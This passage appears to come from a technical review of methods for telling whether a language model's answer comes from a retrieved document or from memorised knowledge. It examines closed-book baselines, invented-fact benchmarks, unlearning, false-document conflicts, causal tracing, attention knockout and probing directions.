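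A document that contains the correct answer also turns a test of recall into something closer to a choice. The two kinds of test can give very different results. In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues reported testing 31 models on six kinds of fact, with no document in the prompt. When asked who wrote each of 500 books, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights got none right. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the correct author and to one wrong author, every model gave the correct author the higher probability at least half the time.

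A model choosing at random would also score about 50%. With 500 questions, its score would fall between about 46% and 54% nineteen times out of twenty, so a score near 50% is little evidence that a particular model remembers anything. No score was below 50% for any model or kind of fact, which suggests a weak overall preference for correct answers. But a model might prefer the correct author without remembering the fact, because the name is common or suits the language of the title.

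Fouilhé and colleagues attribute the zeros to facts that the models never stored. Their choice test makes that less certain, though it doesn't show that the models did store them. A memory too weak to produce a name on its own might still make a model more likely to give that name when a document supplies it.

*When Context Misleads* (2026) tests a method for recovering correct answers from memory when the document is wrong, and treats the closed-book score as a limit on how much such a method can recover. That is a reasonable working estimate, but a model could exceed it if the document triggers recall or names the right answer among others.

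Closed-book scores are also harder to interpret when a question requires several facts, because the model may remember only some of them. *Hi-Q* (2026), which describes a system that breaks such questions into smaller searches, uses low closed-book scores as one of several controls to argue that the system's gains don't come from memorization. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, GPT-4o-mini got 13.1% exactly right closed-book and GPT-5 got 25%. But *Hi-Q* reports that GPT-5 often supplied intermediate names that the system had never retrieved. Suppose a model knows half of all individual facts and each question needs two unrelated ones. It would answer 25% of the questions closed-book, but memory could supply at least one fact for 75% of them.

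### What the closed-book run is good for

A closed-book run is useful for finding questions that the model could have answered from memory, without the document. *PAIRS* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide when to search. The system answers each question twice without retrieving anything, once directly and once after writing its own passage. If the two answers agree, it skips the search. This happened for about a quarter of the questions across six test sets, and average accuracy was slightly higher than with a standard system that always searched. The method doesn't require knowing which source the model would have used, because when the system skips the search, there is no retrieved document for the answer to come from.

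Zhou and colleagues use closed-book runs to choose which questions to study, so that they don't attribute errors to the document that the model would have made anyway. They describe their result as "a behavioral transition, not stable parametric knowledge". They also warn that the set of questions differs for each model, which makes models difficult to compare. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) selects questions in a similar way but treats the closed-book prompt as a check on whether the model "already encodes the correct answer". That is a stronger claim, since a model may guess correctly or fail to recall an answer it has encoded.

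Closed-book runs can also help measure what retrieval adds. According to the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), we can credit retrieval with a gain on a question only if we show that the model couldn't answer correctly without the evidence and that the evidence changed its answer. This is a good rule for gains, and under it retrieval would get credit for 30% to 40% of the questions in the 60/90 example. But the rule doesn't identify the source of the other correct answers, and the survey notes that a model may still draw on prior knowledge when it answers correctly with the right evidence.

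### Evaluations that conclude more

*From Crawled to Published* (2025) compares a question-answering system with the same model working without retrieved text, and calls a benchmark "parametric-dominated" when the closed-book model can already give most of the system's correct answers. This shows that memory could have supplied those answers, but the benchmark would get the same label if Model A took every one of them from the documents. On a set of questions about financial figures, the closed-book score was close to zero, and the paper concludes that the model "provably does not know" the figures. Financial figures are hard to guess, so memory probably contributed little, but a failed closed-book run can't prove that the model hadn't stored them.

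*IRB* reports that when retrieval fails, models that have the correct information in memory effectively prioritize it over the retrieved text. GPT-5 still answered 55.4% of questions correctly after a failed retrieval. However, *IRB* counts a retrieval as successful only if the top five documents include all those marked as relevant, so a failed retrieval could still have returned a passage containing the answer. Even when no passage contained it, a model that relies on memory when its documents are useless might still use them when they are helpful.

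*LiveBrowseComp* examines whether search agents use search to find answers or only to check answers they could give without it. Across 24 combinations of models and benchmarks, closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% to 62%. The paper acknowledges that these scores don't prove memorization and adds two tests of what agents do while searching.

In one of them, the researchers removed every document that supported the correct answer and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. The average score was 26.1% closed-book and fell to 6.2% with only those documents. The paper takes this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. But Model B would have kept its closed-book answers, while an agent like Model A, which reads whatever it finds, would have lost many of them. The fall therefore doesn't show that the agents would have relied on memory if the supporting documents had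 been available.

The other test gives better evidence because it examines the searches. For each query, the researchers checked whether the key information had first appeared in the agent's reasoning or in a search result. In every model they tested, it had first appeared in the agent's reasoning for more than half of the queries. This suggests that memory often guided the search, although an agent could have abandoned its first guess and taken the final answer from a page it found.

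## Experiments that remove the memory or set it against the document

A closed-book run shows how well a model answers without the document. Testing whether the document is enough without the memory requires a model that doesn't know the fact, as in the right-hand column of the France table. Researchers either look for facts the model never learned, or build or alter a model so that it doesn't know a particular fact. Each of these methods changes something besides the memory.

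### Invented facts

The simplest method is to make the facts up. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) started with 100 short texts on well-known subjects such as the Apollo programme, mostly the openings of Wikipedia articles, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every text by replacing its people, places, organisations, dates and quantities with invented ones. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, the dead and injured still had to add up to the stated number of casualties. Answering the questions takes the same steps as with the original text, but the model can't have memorized the new answers.

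All nine models did worse on the invented texts, even though the prompt always told them to use only the document. Accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacement. It fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points on questions whose answers the text states outright, which are the most similar to the question about France. This second drop was statistically significant for six models.

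The models may have answered the original questions from memory. In an extreme version of this idea, which Tighidet and colleagues call the Strong Parametric Shortcut Hypothesis, a model skips the reasoning and recalls a stored answer. A model that did this with an invented text should give the answer from the real one, but only 1.0–3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the real answer. Invented names might have failed to remind the models of the real facts, so the researchers also tested four models on texts that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still only 2.0–3.2%.

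This is good evidence that recalled answers rarely replace the document's answer when the two differ, but we can infer little from it about cases where they match. A model that recalled its answers whenever the document agreed with them would get those questions right, so the shortcut would never show up among its errors.

The fall in accuracy may not come from losing the memorized answers, either. Replacing a name takes away everything the model knew about that person or place, not just the fact in question. Tighidet and colleagues tested 400 questions whose answers stay the same after the replacement. Changing only the numbers and dates lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's accuracy by 4.5 points, although any answer it had memorized would still have been correct. They also counted how often each name occurred in OLMo-3-7B-Think's training text. If the fall came from losing well-learned facts, accuracy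 should have dropped most on texts full of common names, but they found no clear relationship.

Questions about real events from after a model's training avoid the strangeness of invented names. But the model may be able to predict the outcomes, and its next version may have learned the answers. These questions also differ from those the model can answer from memory, so a difference in accuracy may reflect the questions rather than the memory.

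### Facts missing from the training text

*NanoKnow* has the same difficulty, even though its builders could search the training text. The nanochat models learned from a public collection of about 97 million web documents. For each question, the builders retrieved 100 of these documents, looked for the answer in them, and had a language model check that the passage answered the question. They found support for 66% of the questions from Natural Questions and 71% of those from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Without a document to read, a model with 1.9 billion weights correctly answered only 0.8% of the remaining questions from Natural Questions and 1.5% of those from SQuAD.

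When the prompt included SQuAD's own passage, this model answered 68.8% of the questions whose answers were missing from its training text, so the document alone is usually enough for this model. It answered 73.6% of the questions whose answers were in the training text, and *NanoKnow* takes the difference as a sign that memory complements the document.

That conclusion is less secure. The model could answer only 17% of the second group closed-book, so most of the "known" facts were ones it couldn't recall. One of the smallest models could recall almost none of them (0.2%), yet when given the passage it too scored slightly higher on that group (8.1%) than on the other (6.8%). Memorized answers can hardly explain that difference, which could instead come from the group having easier questions. The size of the gap also depends on how the answers are marked. For the 1.9-billion-weight model,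 it is 4.8 points when a language model judges them and 11.8 points when they have to contain the expected wording.

Training a model from scratch lets researchers choose at random which facts it sees, which makes the known and unknown facts comparable. For *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind UniKnow, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university and a field of study. They trained small models on biographies of a random half of these people and kept the other half for testing.

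What the models learned to do depended heavily on how the training text presented the facts:

| Training text | Result |
|---|---|
| Each document gives a person's details once | Models recall facts but can't read them from a document |
| Each document repeats the details in other words | Models do both, and follow the document when it contradicts memory |
| As above, but 1% of the details in the leading paragraph are wrong | Models come to follow memory, and correctly read only 31.5% of details about new people |
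| As above, but some people appear far more often than others | Models correctly read 84% of details about new people, and follow memory mainly for the frequent ones |

The third row shows how the redundant case can mislead an evaluator. That model had learned its 50,000 people well, so it would probably have done well on questions about them with a true biography in the prompt. An evaluator might have concluded that either source was enough, even though the model would have failed about two times in three using the document alone.

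Kim and colleagues tested known facts without a document, unknown facts with a true one, and known facts with a false one. They didn't test known facts with a true document, which is the redundant case. That case did arise during training, since the model could predict the second mention of a birthday by copying the first mention or by recalling the date, but training rewards the right word either way.

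### Making a model forget

*Unlearning* changes the weights of a trained model so that it stops producing certain facts. Unlike the other methods, it seems to allow a comparison of the same model with and without one memory. An experimenter could make the model unlearn the capital of France, then ask the question again with the document in the prompt.

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, did this with facts about invented authors. Two models had first learned the facts through extra training. The researchers then applied six unlearning methods to 5% of the authors and asked about them with and without a passage containing the answer. These are the shares of correct answers for three of the methods on the smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT:

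| Method | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, which makes the correct answer less probable | 19% | 81% |
| UNDIAL, which trains the model towards altered answers | 39% | 82% |
| RMU, which scrambles the model's internal response to the facts | 0% | 0% |

Unlearning damaged the model's ability to read the document as well as its memory, so the last row does not show that the document was useless without the memory. Even when the document contained the answer, the model produced strings of meaningless syllables. Peng and colleagues explain that RMU distorts how the model represents the words of the forgotten fact, wherever they occur, and that NPO discourages the correct answer even when a document supplies it.

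They repaired the damage by adding a third goal to the training. Besides forgetting the chosen facts and keeping the others, the model had to respond as the original model did whenever the prompt contained the relevant passage. RMU's open-book score then rose to 99%, while its closed-book score stayed at 1%. This is useful for a company that has to delete personal data but wants its model to read a customer's own files. But it doesn't show that the original model could have answered from the passage alone, because the researchers trained the new model to reproduce the original's open-book answers to these same questions.

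Unlearning may also leave the memory in place. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports recovering supposedly forgotten facts without changing the weights, by emphasising certain keywords in the prompt. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term *split forgetting* for cases where a fact is no longer available by one route but still is by another. This is a serious problem for tracing an answer's source, because a document about the fact contains many of the same keywords and might revive the suppressed memory.

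Retraining without the facts would remove them for certain, but it produces a different model. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a model trained to look facts up in a separate store instead of keeping them in its weights. Experimenters can delete an entry without changing the weights, or block look-ups to disable the whole store. This comes close to switching memory off, but only because the memory has become something like a second document, so it doesn't show how an ordinary model uses facts in its weights.

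Researchers can also edit a fact in the model, so that it recalls Lyon instead of Paris. This completes the comparison with the major and the sergeant. But the document still correctly says Paris, so the experiment no longer tests two sources that agree.

### Giving the model a false document

Changing the document is an easier way to create the same disagreement. In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) studied Atlas, a language model trained together with a search component. They kept only the questions that Atlas answered correctly both with and without a document, and put a different answer in the document.

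Asked for the capital of Sweden, Atlas gave "Stockholm" a probability of 0.84 when the document named Stockholm. When the document said that Milan had become Sweden's capital in 1634, Atlas answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.95. When the document called Milan the capital of Italy, Atlas answered "Stockholm" again, with a probability of 0.64. So it copied from a document that seemed to answer the question and otherwise answered from memory. Across the questions, it mostly copied. Farahani and Johansson caution that a model without Atlas's special training might behave differently.

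Training makes a large difference to which source a model uses. Kim and colleagues gave false documents to two ordinary models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Before tuning, Pythia-6.9B gave the answer from memory 87% of the time and the document's answer 5% of the time. After tuning, it gave the answer from memory 18% of the time and the document's answer 78% of the time. Olmo-7B went from giving the document's answer 39% of the time to 72%. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* likewise reports that models rely more on the supplied text, and less on memory, if their tuning examples include such text.

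Farahani and Johansson conclude from their results that Atlas relies more on the document when it could use either source. Either source alone would initially have produced the answer to the questions they chose, but this was no longer true once the document named the wrong city.

### Model C

A third imaginary model shows why that matters. Model A reads whenever it has a document, and Model B recalls whenever it can. Model C recalls when its memory and the document agree, and follows the document when they differ.

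| Document, for a model that knows the fact | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Tokyo | Reads: "Tokyo" | Recalls: "Paris" | Reads: "Tokyo" |
| Names Paris | Reads: "Paris" | Recalls: "Paris" | Recalls: "Paris" |

The false document separates Model B from Models A and C, but it can't distinguish A from C, which use different sources when document and memory agree. A model could also do the opposite of Model C, answering from the document when the two agree and from memory when they conflict. It would look like Model B in every conflict. So even if a tuned Pythia follows the document in 78% of conflicts, it could be using the document in all, some or none of the cases where document and memory agree.

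Model C may be plausible even though it has to detect the disagreement before it chooses a source. It could work like the model in the neuroscientist example, which recalls an answer and overwrites it only if the document gives a different one. It might not even need a separate comparison. If an unexpected word in the document triggered stronger copying than an expected one, the network would behave much like Model C.

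Contradicting a model's memory may affect how it processes a text. Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the details, mixing familiar facts with invented ones. Accuracy was lowest with 50–80% of the details replaced, and in six of seven models it rose again by 0.4 to 0.9 points when all of them were replaced. These rises are too small to prove anything by themselves, but we would expect them if a text that contradicts memory were harder to use than one that is only unfamiliar. A true document about a fact the model knows does not contradict its memory.

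The conflict result would also apply when the document and memory agree if the model's choice of source didn't depend on whether their answers matched. The choice might depend on how familiar the subject is, or how reliable the document sounds. These are the same whether the document names Paris or Tokyo, so the model would use the same source in both cases.

### A signal found under agreement

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, come closest to testing this, because they took measurements where the two sources agree and used those measurements where the sources conflict. They also varied how authoritative a claim sounded. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim that the grass was purple 90% of the time when the prompt's wording was "definitely purple", but 14% of the time when the claim was presented as an unverified rumour.

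They then took prompts whose claims were true, so that document and memory gave the same colour, and calculated the difference between the model's average internal activity on the authoritative prompts and on the doubtful ones. This difference gave them a direction along which they could push the activity. Pushing it towards authority on the false rumours raised the share of answers that followed the document from 14% to 76%. Pushing it the other way on the confident false claims lowered that share from 90% to 6%.

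Pushing a model hard along this direction may force it into states it would never enter by itself. Shih and colleagues ran a more careful test, swapping the naturally occurring values along the direction between matched confident and doubtful prompts. They report that the swaps closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while swaps along random directions closed almost none. However, their measure adds the effects of swapping both ways, so a perfect exchange would score 200%. On average, one swap reproduced about a third of the effect of authority in Qwen and 15% in OLMo.

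This suggests that agreement and conflict have something in common inside the model, because a signal that is present when the sources agree helps determine which one the model follows when they disagree. But Model C might register how reliable every document sounds and use that information only after it finds a contradiction. The experimenters couldn't check this from the answers, because when the sources agree, the answer is the same whether or not the model uses the signal.

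Other results in the same study show that a signal can be present but have little effect. With questions about states and countries, the direction learned from one subject distinguished confident from doubtful prompts almost perfectly in the other, but swapping values along it at any single layer hardly changed which source the model followed. Adding redundant instructions to the prompt cut the natural effect of authority from 45 to 12 percentage points for countries and from 49 to 7 for states, although the signal remained easy to detect. If redundant instructions can weaken the signal's effect while leaving it easy to detect, the difference between a true document and a false one might do so too.

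### Averages and single answers

Experiments with unknown facts let us estimate how often the document alone would be enough, which no run on a known fact can do. Tighidet and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered a question about a real text, it also correctly answered the matching questions about the invented texts about 94% of the time. So when the model correctly answers a new question of the same kind, we can be fairly confident that it could have done so without having memorized the answer.

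That figure doesn't show how the model answered the question about the real text. Model A would have read the answer in the text, while Models B and C would have recalled it if they had memorized it, and all three could read the invented versions equally well. Even where the model failed on an invented version, we can't conclude that its original answer came from memory, because the familiar names may only have made the real text easier to read.

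## What measurements inside the model show

The answer "Paris" would be the same from either source, and using a false document changes the case being studied. The remaining option is to look inside the network during the open-book run. If reading and recall leave different traces there, a researcher could check which of them took place while the model was producing "Paris".

Earlier research suggests where in a model to look for the source of an answer. A model splits its prompt into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and keeps an internal state for each one, a list of thousands of numbers. In every layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) process each token's state separately. When a model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" without a document, the MLPs seem to retrieve facts about the Space Needle at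 the last token of its name, which is the *subject* of the question. Attention heads then bring the relevant fact to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. If the model reads the answer in a document instead, attention heads should bring it from the answer word in that document.

### Three ways to look inside

*Causal tracing*, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes three runs:

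1. Run the model normally and save its internal states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to some of the words, so that the probability of the answer drops.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put one of the saved states back.

The *indirect effect* of that state is the probability of the answer in the third run minus its probability in the second. If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.90 to 0.10 and restoring one state raises it to 0.30, the indirect effect is 0.20. It measures how much of the answer's probability that state can restore by itself.

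*Attention knockout*, from a 2023 paper by Geva and colleagues, blocks a route between tokens instead of restoring a state. An attention head scores each earlier token and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so the head takes no information from that token. To apply the but-for test to a route, such as the one from the subject to the last token, the researcher blocks it and measures how far the probability of the answer falls.

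*Projection onto a direction* measures a state without changing it. A direction is another list of numbers, as long as the state. To project the state onto it, we multiply the matching numbers and add the products, so a state of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. If researchers have found a direction along which states differ between reading and recall, they can project a new state onto it to see whether that state more closely resembles reading or recall. The quality of the examples they used to find the direction limits how accurate this measurement can be.

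### Blocking the route from memory

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, used the first two methods on something close to the redundant case. They tested two models that are now old, Llama-2 (7 billion weights) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion), on 1,209 unfinished statements (for example, "Eavan Boland was born in", completed by "Dublin"). The statements came from a collection of facts that such models tend to know. For each statement, GPT-4 wrote five passages of about 20 words, and the answer appeared exactly once among them.

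| Measurement | Without a document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect at the subject, Llama-2, 50 examples | 0.2 | 0.0375 |
| Loss of probability when blocking the subject, Llama-2 | 95% | Under 5% |
| Loss of probability when blocking the subject, Phi-2 | Nearly 60% | Under 5% |
| Loss of probability when blocking the document's answer word, Llama-2 | Not applicable | 20% |
| Loss of probability when blocking the document's answer word, Phi-2 | Not applicable | 25% |

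Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the models take a "shortcut", relying mainly on the document and barely using their memory.

*Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a second account by much the same team, gives some different figures. It reports that the indirect effect falls about 10-fold in Llama-2 and 35-fold in Phi-2. It also includes the 20% and 25% losses, but as the result of blocking the subject *without* a document. In both accounts, blocking the subject causes a loss of under 5% when the document is present, but the figures for the document's answer word are less certain.

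### Inactive or unnecessary?

When either source alone would produce the answer, blocking one should change little even if the model was using it. This is Mueller's objection to testing components one at a time. The loss of under 5% therefore shows that the models didn't need the route from the subject, but they may still have been using it.

The same reasoning applies to the document. If the first account's figures are right, blocking its answer word left 75–80% of the answer's probability in place. Memory could have supplied what remained, but later words in the document could also have picked up "Dublin" from the answer word and passed it on. Wadhwa and colleagues report blocking the subject and the answer word only separately. Blocking both together would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, because the answer's probability should fall sharply if memory was compensating.

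They also blocked only the subject in the question. Boland's name appears in the document too, so a model could have recalled "Dublin" at that mention and passed it to the last token by an unblocked route.

The causal tracing result is harder to explain away. In the runs with a document, Wadhwa and colleagues disabled both sources by adding noise to the document and the subject, then restored the states at the subject from the normal open-book run. This is close to the test that separates Model 1 from Model 2, in which we remove the document, hold recall at its actual value and check whether the model still gives the answer. If Llama-2 had been recalling "Dublin" at the subject as strongly as it does without a document, restoring those states should have recovered the answer about as well as it does without one. The effect was less than a fifth as large, which suggests that the document weakened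 recall, as preemption would.

But the two conditions also differed in how much noise the researchers added. They added it only to the subject when there was no document, but also to about a hundred other words when there was one. The last token was drawing on those noisy words too, which could have masked the effect of the restored state even if it carried the same memory. A useful control would be to add the same noise to a document about something else, such as snow. If the indirect effect fell just as far as with the original document, noise would be the likelier explanation.

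Adding noise only to the subject in both conditions wouldn't solve the problem. With the document intact, the probability of "Dublin" might fall only from 0.99 to 0.97. Restoring the subject's state could then raise it by about 0.02 at most, however strongly the model was recalling the fact.

The prompt also favoured reading the answer from the document, since it included an instruction to use the context "and not prior knowledge". In Wadhwa and colleagues' printed example, the document begins with the words of the question, "Eavan Boland was born in", so a model could get "Dublin" by continuing a phrase it had just seen. Results from such a prompt may not apply to one that leaves the choice of source open.

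A third measurement gives less extreme results. Wadhwa and colleagues measured how much attention heads contributed to the last token, keeping the top 5% of values. Adding the document reduced the subject's average contribution from 9.0 to 5.6 in Llama-2 and from 72.6 to 10.7 in Phi-2. In Llama-2, the document's answer word contributed 7.1, not much more than the subject. The subject's contribution of 5.6 doesn't seem minimal, but it need not be a recalled answer, since the model also needs the subject to find the right person's birthplace in the document.

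*From Parameters to Answers* (2026) makes the related point that when changing a state changes the answer, that state may have carried the answer's content or only guided later layers towards it.

### Two directions instead of one

In a study that first appeared in November 2025 and was later revised, Islam and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about cases where the sources agree. They point out that the single direction often used in earlier work, with the document at one end and memory at the other, can't represent agreement properly.

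Suppose the dial shows the strength of the document's signal minus the strength of memory's. If both signals have strength 5, it reads 0. If both are absent, it also reads 0. Their proof covers any single direction. Let c be the document's contribution to a state and p the contribution of memory. A direction that responds to both gives the reading

> reading = a·c + b·p

where a and b depend on the direction. If we add some amount d to c and subtract (a/b)·d from p, the reading stays the same. There are two unknowns and only one equation, so the reading can't determine both contributions.

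Their method uses two perpendicular directions. They wrote three versions of each prompt, all including the document. One told the model to ignore the document, one to consider it, and one to consider only the document. They then looked for layers where moving a state from one version to another also moved the answer. At those layers they fitted the two directions, naming one for memory and one for the document according to which instruction's states projected more strongly onto it. They projected the state at the answer word onto each direction and divided each score by the sum of the two, so the shares add up to 1.

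Islam and colleagues fitted the directions on OpenBookQA, a set of common-sense questions, and applied them to that set and three others. Llama-3.1-8B had a larger document share on two sets made up mostly of conflicts between the two sources, and a larger memory share on OpenBookQA and StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. They conclude that models rely more on the document when the sources conflict and more on memory when they agree.

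The evidence for the second half of that conclusion comes from graphs and the make-up of the question sets; there is no table of scores for the agreeing cases. The conflict sets ask about facts stated in a false document, while the other two sets require common sense and give the model less to copy. The larger memory share could therefore come from the kind of question rather than from agreement between document and memory.

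Their revised version has more informative figures, from a check of how the scores change with the amount of document in the prompt. These are the scores before the division, with the shares they imply:

| Document in the prompt | Memory score | Document score | Memory share | Document share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.24 | 77% | 23% |
| First 50 tokens | 0.65 | 0.58 | 53% | 47% |
| All of it | 0.85 | 0.87 | 49% | 51% |

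Memory's share falls from 77% to 49%, but its own score is slightly higher with the full document than with none. Islam and colleagues take this to mean that a full document strongly activates both sources instead of suppressing memory. That would fit overdetermination better than preemption, although the check isn't limited to cases where the two sources agree.

The shares hide this because they reduce two scores to one number. A share of 50% can mean both signals are strong or both are weak, which is the ambiguity the second direction was supposed to remove. The scores before the division are much more useful for the redundant case.

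It is less clear what the two directions measure. The document score is 0.24 even when there is no document, so that direction must respond to something besides text the model has read. Islam and colleagues derived both directions from instructions to use or ignore the document, so a state may reflect the instruction as well as the process that produces the answer. They can check whether moving a state changes the answer from one source's to the other's, but only when the sources conflict, because both instructions lead to "Paris" when the sources agree.

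They also argue that two directions are enough because two account for nearly all the variation among states at the answer word. But that figure includes variation unrelated to sources. Their formula also squares values that are already squared, which exaggerates the share of the strongest directions.

Experiments by Shih and colleagues give another reason for caution about extra directions. In their swaps between authoritative and doubtful prompts, one direction reproduced 33% of authority's effect and two reproduced 69%. But two directions built from shuffled labels did at least as well in all 99 attempts. A second direction can therefore improve a result without representing what the researchers intended.

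Directions may also work poorly outside the task that produced them. Shih and colleagues tested a direction learned from questions about colours on questions about materials. Swapping values along it reproduced about 4% of the effect, compared with 29% for a direction learned from the materials questions. Islam and colleagues don't swap values this way to calculate their shares, but they do use directions from one set of questions to interpret answers to others.

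### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies could both be right about the same network. Knockout measures how much the answer depends on a route, while projection measures what a state resembles. If a model recalled "Paris" and also copied it from the document, blocking the subject would barely affect the answer. The state at the answer word could still have a high memory score, even if the recalled word had no influence on the answer.

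The causal tracing result fits this account less well, since it suggests that recall at the subject became weaker. But the studies also used different models, questions and instructions. Wadhwa and colleagues had models without instruction tuning complete simple facts and told them not to use prior knowledge. Islam and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models mostly harder questions and told them to consider the document. A common-sense question may not have a single subject at which the model looks up the answer. Applying both methods to the same model, questions and prompts would show how much of the disagreement remains.

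### Heads that read and heads that recall

In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that use the document and those that recall from memory, rather than summarising a whole state. They started from the score the model gave the answer word and worked backwards through the network, dividing the score at each step among the components that had contributed to it. This measured how much each attention head contributed to the answer.

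They compared how much each attention head contributed when a false document led the model to give the document's answer with how much it contributed when the model answered correctly without a document. They called the 100 heads with the largest increase in the first case relative to the second *in-context heads*, and the 100 with the largest decrease *parametric heads*. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads.

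They tested the labels by removing heads. Removing 20 in-context heads when there was a document, or 20 parametric heads when there wasn't, lowered performance by 14–64%, depending on the test. Removing random heads barely changed it. In another test, they took the output of parametric heads from a statement about one person and inserted it into a question about someone else. Llama then gave the first person's details 39% of the time, compared with 7% when they used random heads.

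Removing the parametric heads is the closest anyone has come so far to turning off the model's memory. It greatly reduced closed-book performance but had little effect when the model had a document containing the true answer. This supports the assumption that the document alone is often enough, even for facts the model knows. The support is partial because the model still answered some closed-book questions correctly without those heads, and the questions with true documents weren't limited to facts it knew.

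The reverse test is harder to interpret because removing in-context heads lowered performance even when the model had no document to read. Kahardipraja and colleagues found that some of these heads interpret the question and others copy text. If a model no longer gives the answer after such a removal, it may have lost the ability to interpret the question.

They also trained a classifier to decide whether an answer came from the document, based on how strongly each copying head promoted the answer word. Its AUC was 94–98% across three models. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random answer from the document above a random answer from memory, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The heads' attention located the copied word in the document 84–97% of the time.

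For the question about France, a strong signal from the copying heads would be good evidence that the model read "Paris" in the document. It wouldn't rule out that the model had also recalled the answer, because the classifier measures only copying heads. The classifier was also trained only on examples with false documents. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* argues that methods of this kind "conflate provenance with conflict resolution", since they learn from cases where the model has to choose between two answers.

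Fouilhé and colleagues describe work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which "context heads" and "memory heads" could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. We therefore can't assume that these labels still hold when there is no conflict.

Kahardipraja and colleagues' way of measuring contributions could help because it doesn't require removing anything. A researcher could measure how much the parametric heads contribute to "Paris" when the model answers closed-book, and again when the document also says "Paris". A similar contribution in both cases would suggest that the model was still recalling the answer, while a drop to almost nothing would suggest that the document had preempted recall. The comparison that produced the head labels used false documents, so it doesn't show what happens when the document and memory agree.

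### Backups that take over

Removing a component can also change what the others do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have been expected to encourage this kind of compensation.

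*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for individual heads in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of the model's training text. The method compares how much a head directly adds to the next word's score with how much the score falls when the head's output is replaced. If a head adds 2 points but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.5, other components have made up 1.5. Other components compensated for many heads in later layers, though usually only in part.

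So when Wadhwa and colleagues blocked the subject and the probability fell by less than 5%, the models may have compensated by copying more strongly from the document. If so, the small drop would understate how much memory had been contributing. A backup mechanism that takes over after an intervention also may not have been active before it.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, observed something like this switch. They gave models a false document that directly answered the question, and the models copied from it almost every time. They then calculated a direction from the difference between irrelevant and relevant documents and added it to the model's state at the false answer word. The models' attention to that word fell sharply, their attention to the subject rose, and they often gave the memorized answer instead. On one set of questions, they gave the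 memorized answer up to 66% of the time for Gemma2-2B, 74% for T5Gemma-2B and 25% for a smaller OLMo model.

The rise in attention to the subject is what we would expect if copying had been suppressing recall, as in Model 2. Intervening at the last token didn't restore the memorized answer, apparently because the model had already selected the document as its source by then. Starting the copying took an intervention about a tenth as strong, and it worked at the answer word, the subject or the last token.

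There are two reasons not to apply this directly to the redundant case. First, the document was false, so copying and recall favored different words. Second, the prompt told the models to copy the answer if the document contained it and otherwise to use their own knowledge, which is almost an instruction to behave like Model A. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected their results. The experiment is worth repeating with true documents, because the change in attention could still be visible even though the model would say "Paris" both before and after the intervention.

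### Recognising a familiar document

In May 2026, Yu and colleagues took a different approach, testing whether a model's internal states reveal that a document was in its training data. Their "attribution blind spot" is the redundant case from an auditor's perspective.

Researchers ran nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with and without a passage in the prompt, and recorded the internal state at the last token each time. In each of several layers, they subtracted one state from the other and projected the difference onto a direction. A simple classifier then used these projections to label the passage as *familiar*, meaning the model had probably seen it in training, or unfamiliar. The 250 passages came from Wikipedia, with the familiar ones dating from before late March 2017 and the unfamiliar ones from after the beginning of February 2018.

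The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Methods based on the probabilities the model assigned to the passage's words did little better than guessing, at 0.55–0.60. Adding measurements of the model's output to the internal ones improved the AUC by less than 0.01 on average. So the internal states contained information that was hard to get from the output. When Yu and colleagues matched the two groups by topic in three of the models, the AUC fell by at most 0.06.

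On another benchmark, MIMIR, the AUC was 0.48–0.55, which is no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in where MIMIR's two groups of passages came from. That is puzzling, because such a difference would normally make the groups easier to tell apart. It is also hard to reconcile with their result on a collection of books, where they say the groups differed by domain, yet the AUC was 0.84–0.97. The models may instead have seen both of MIMIR's groups, which come from Wikipedia. Dates may also have raised the AUC in the main test, because a classifier could learn to recognise passages about recent events, and matching by topic wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

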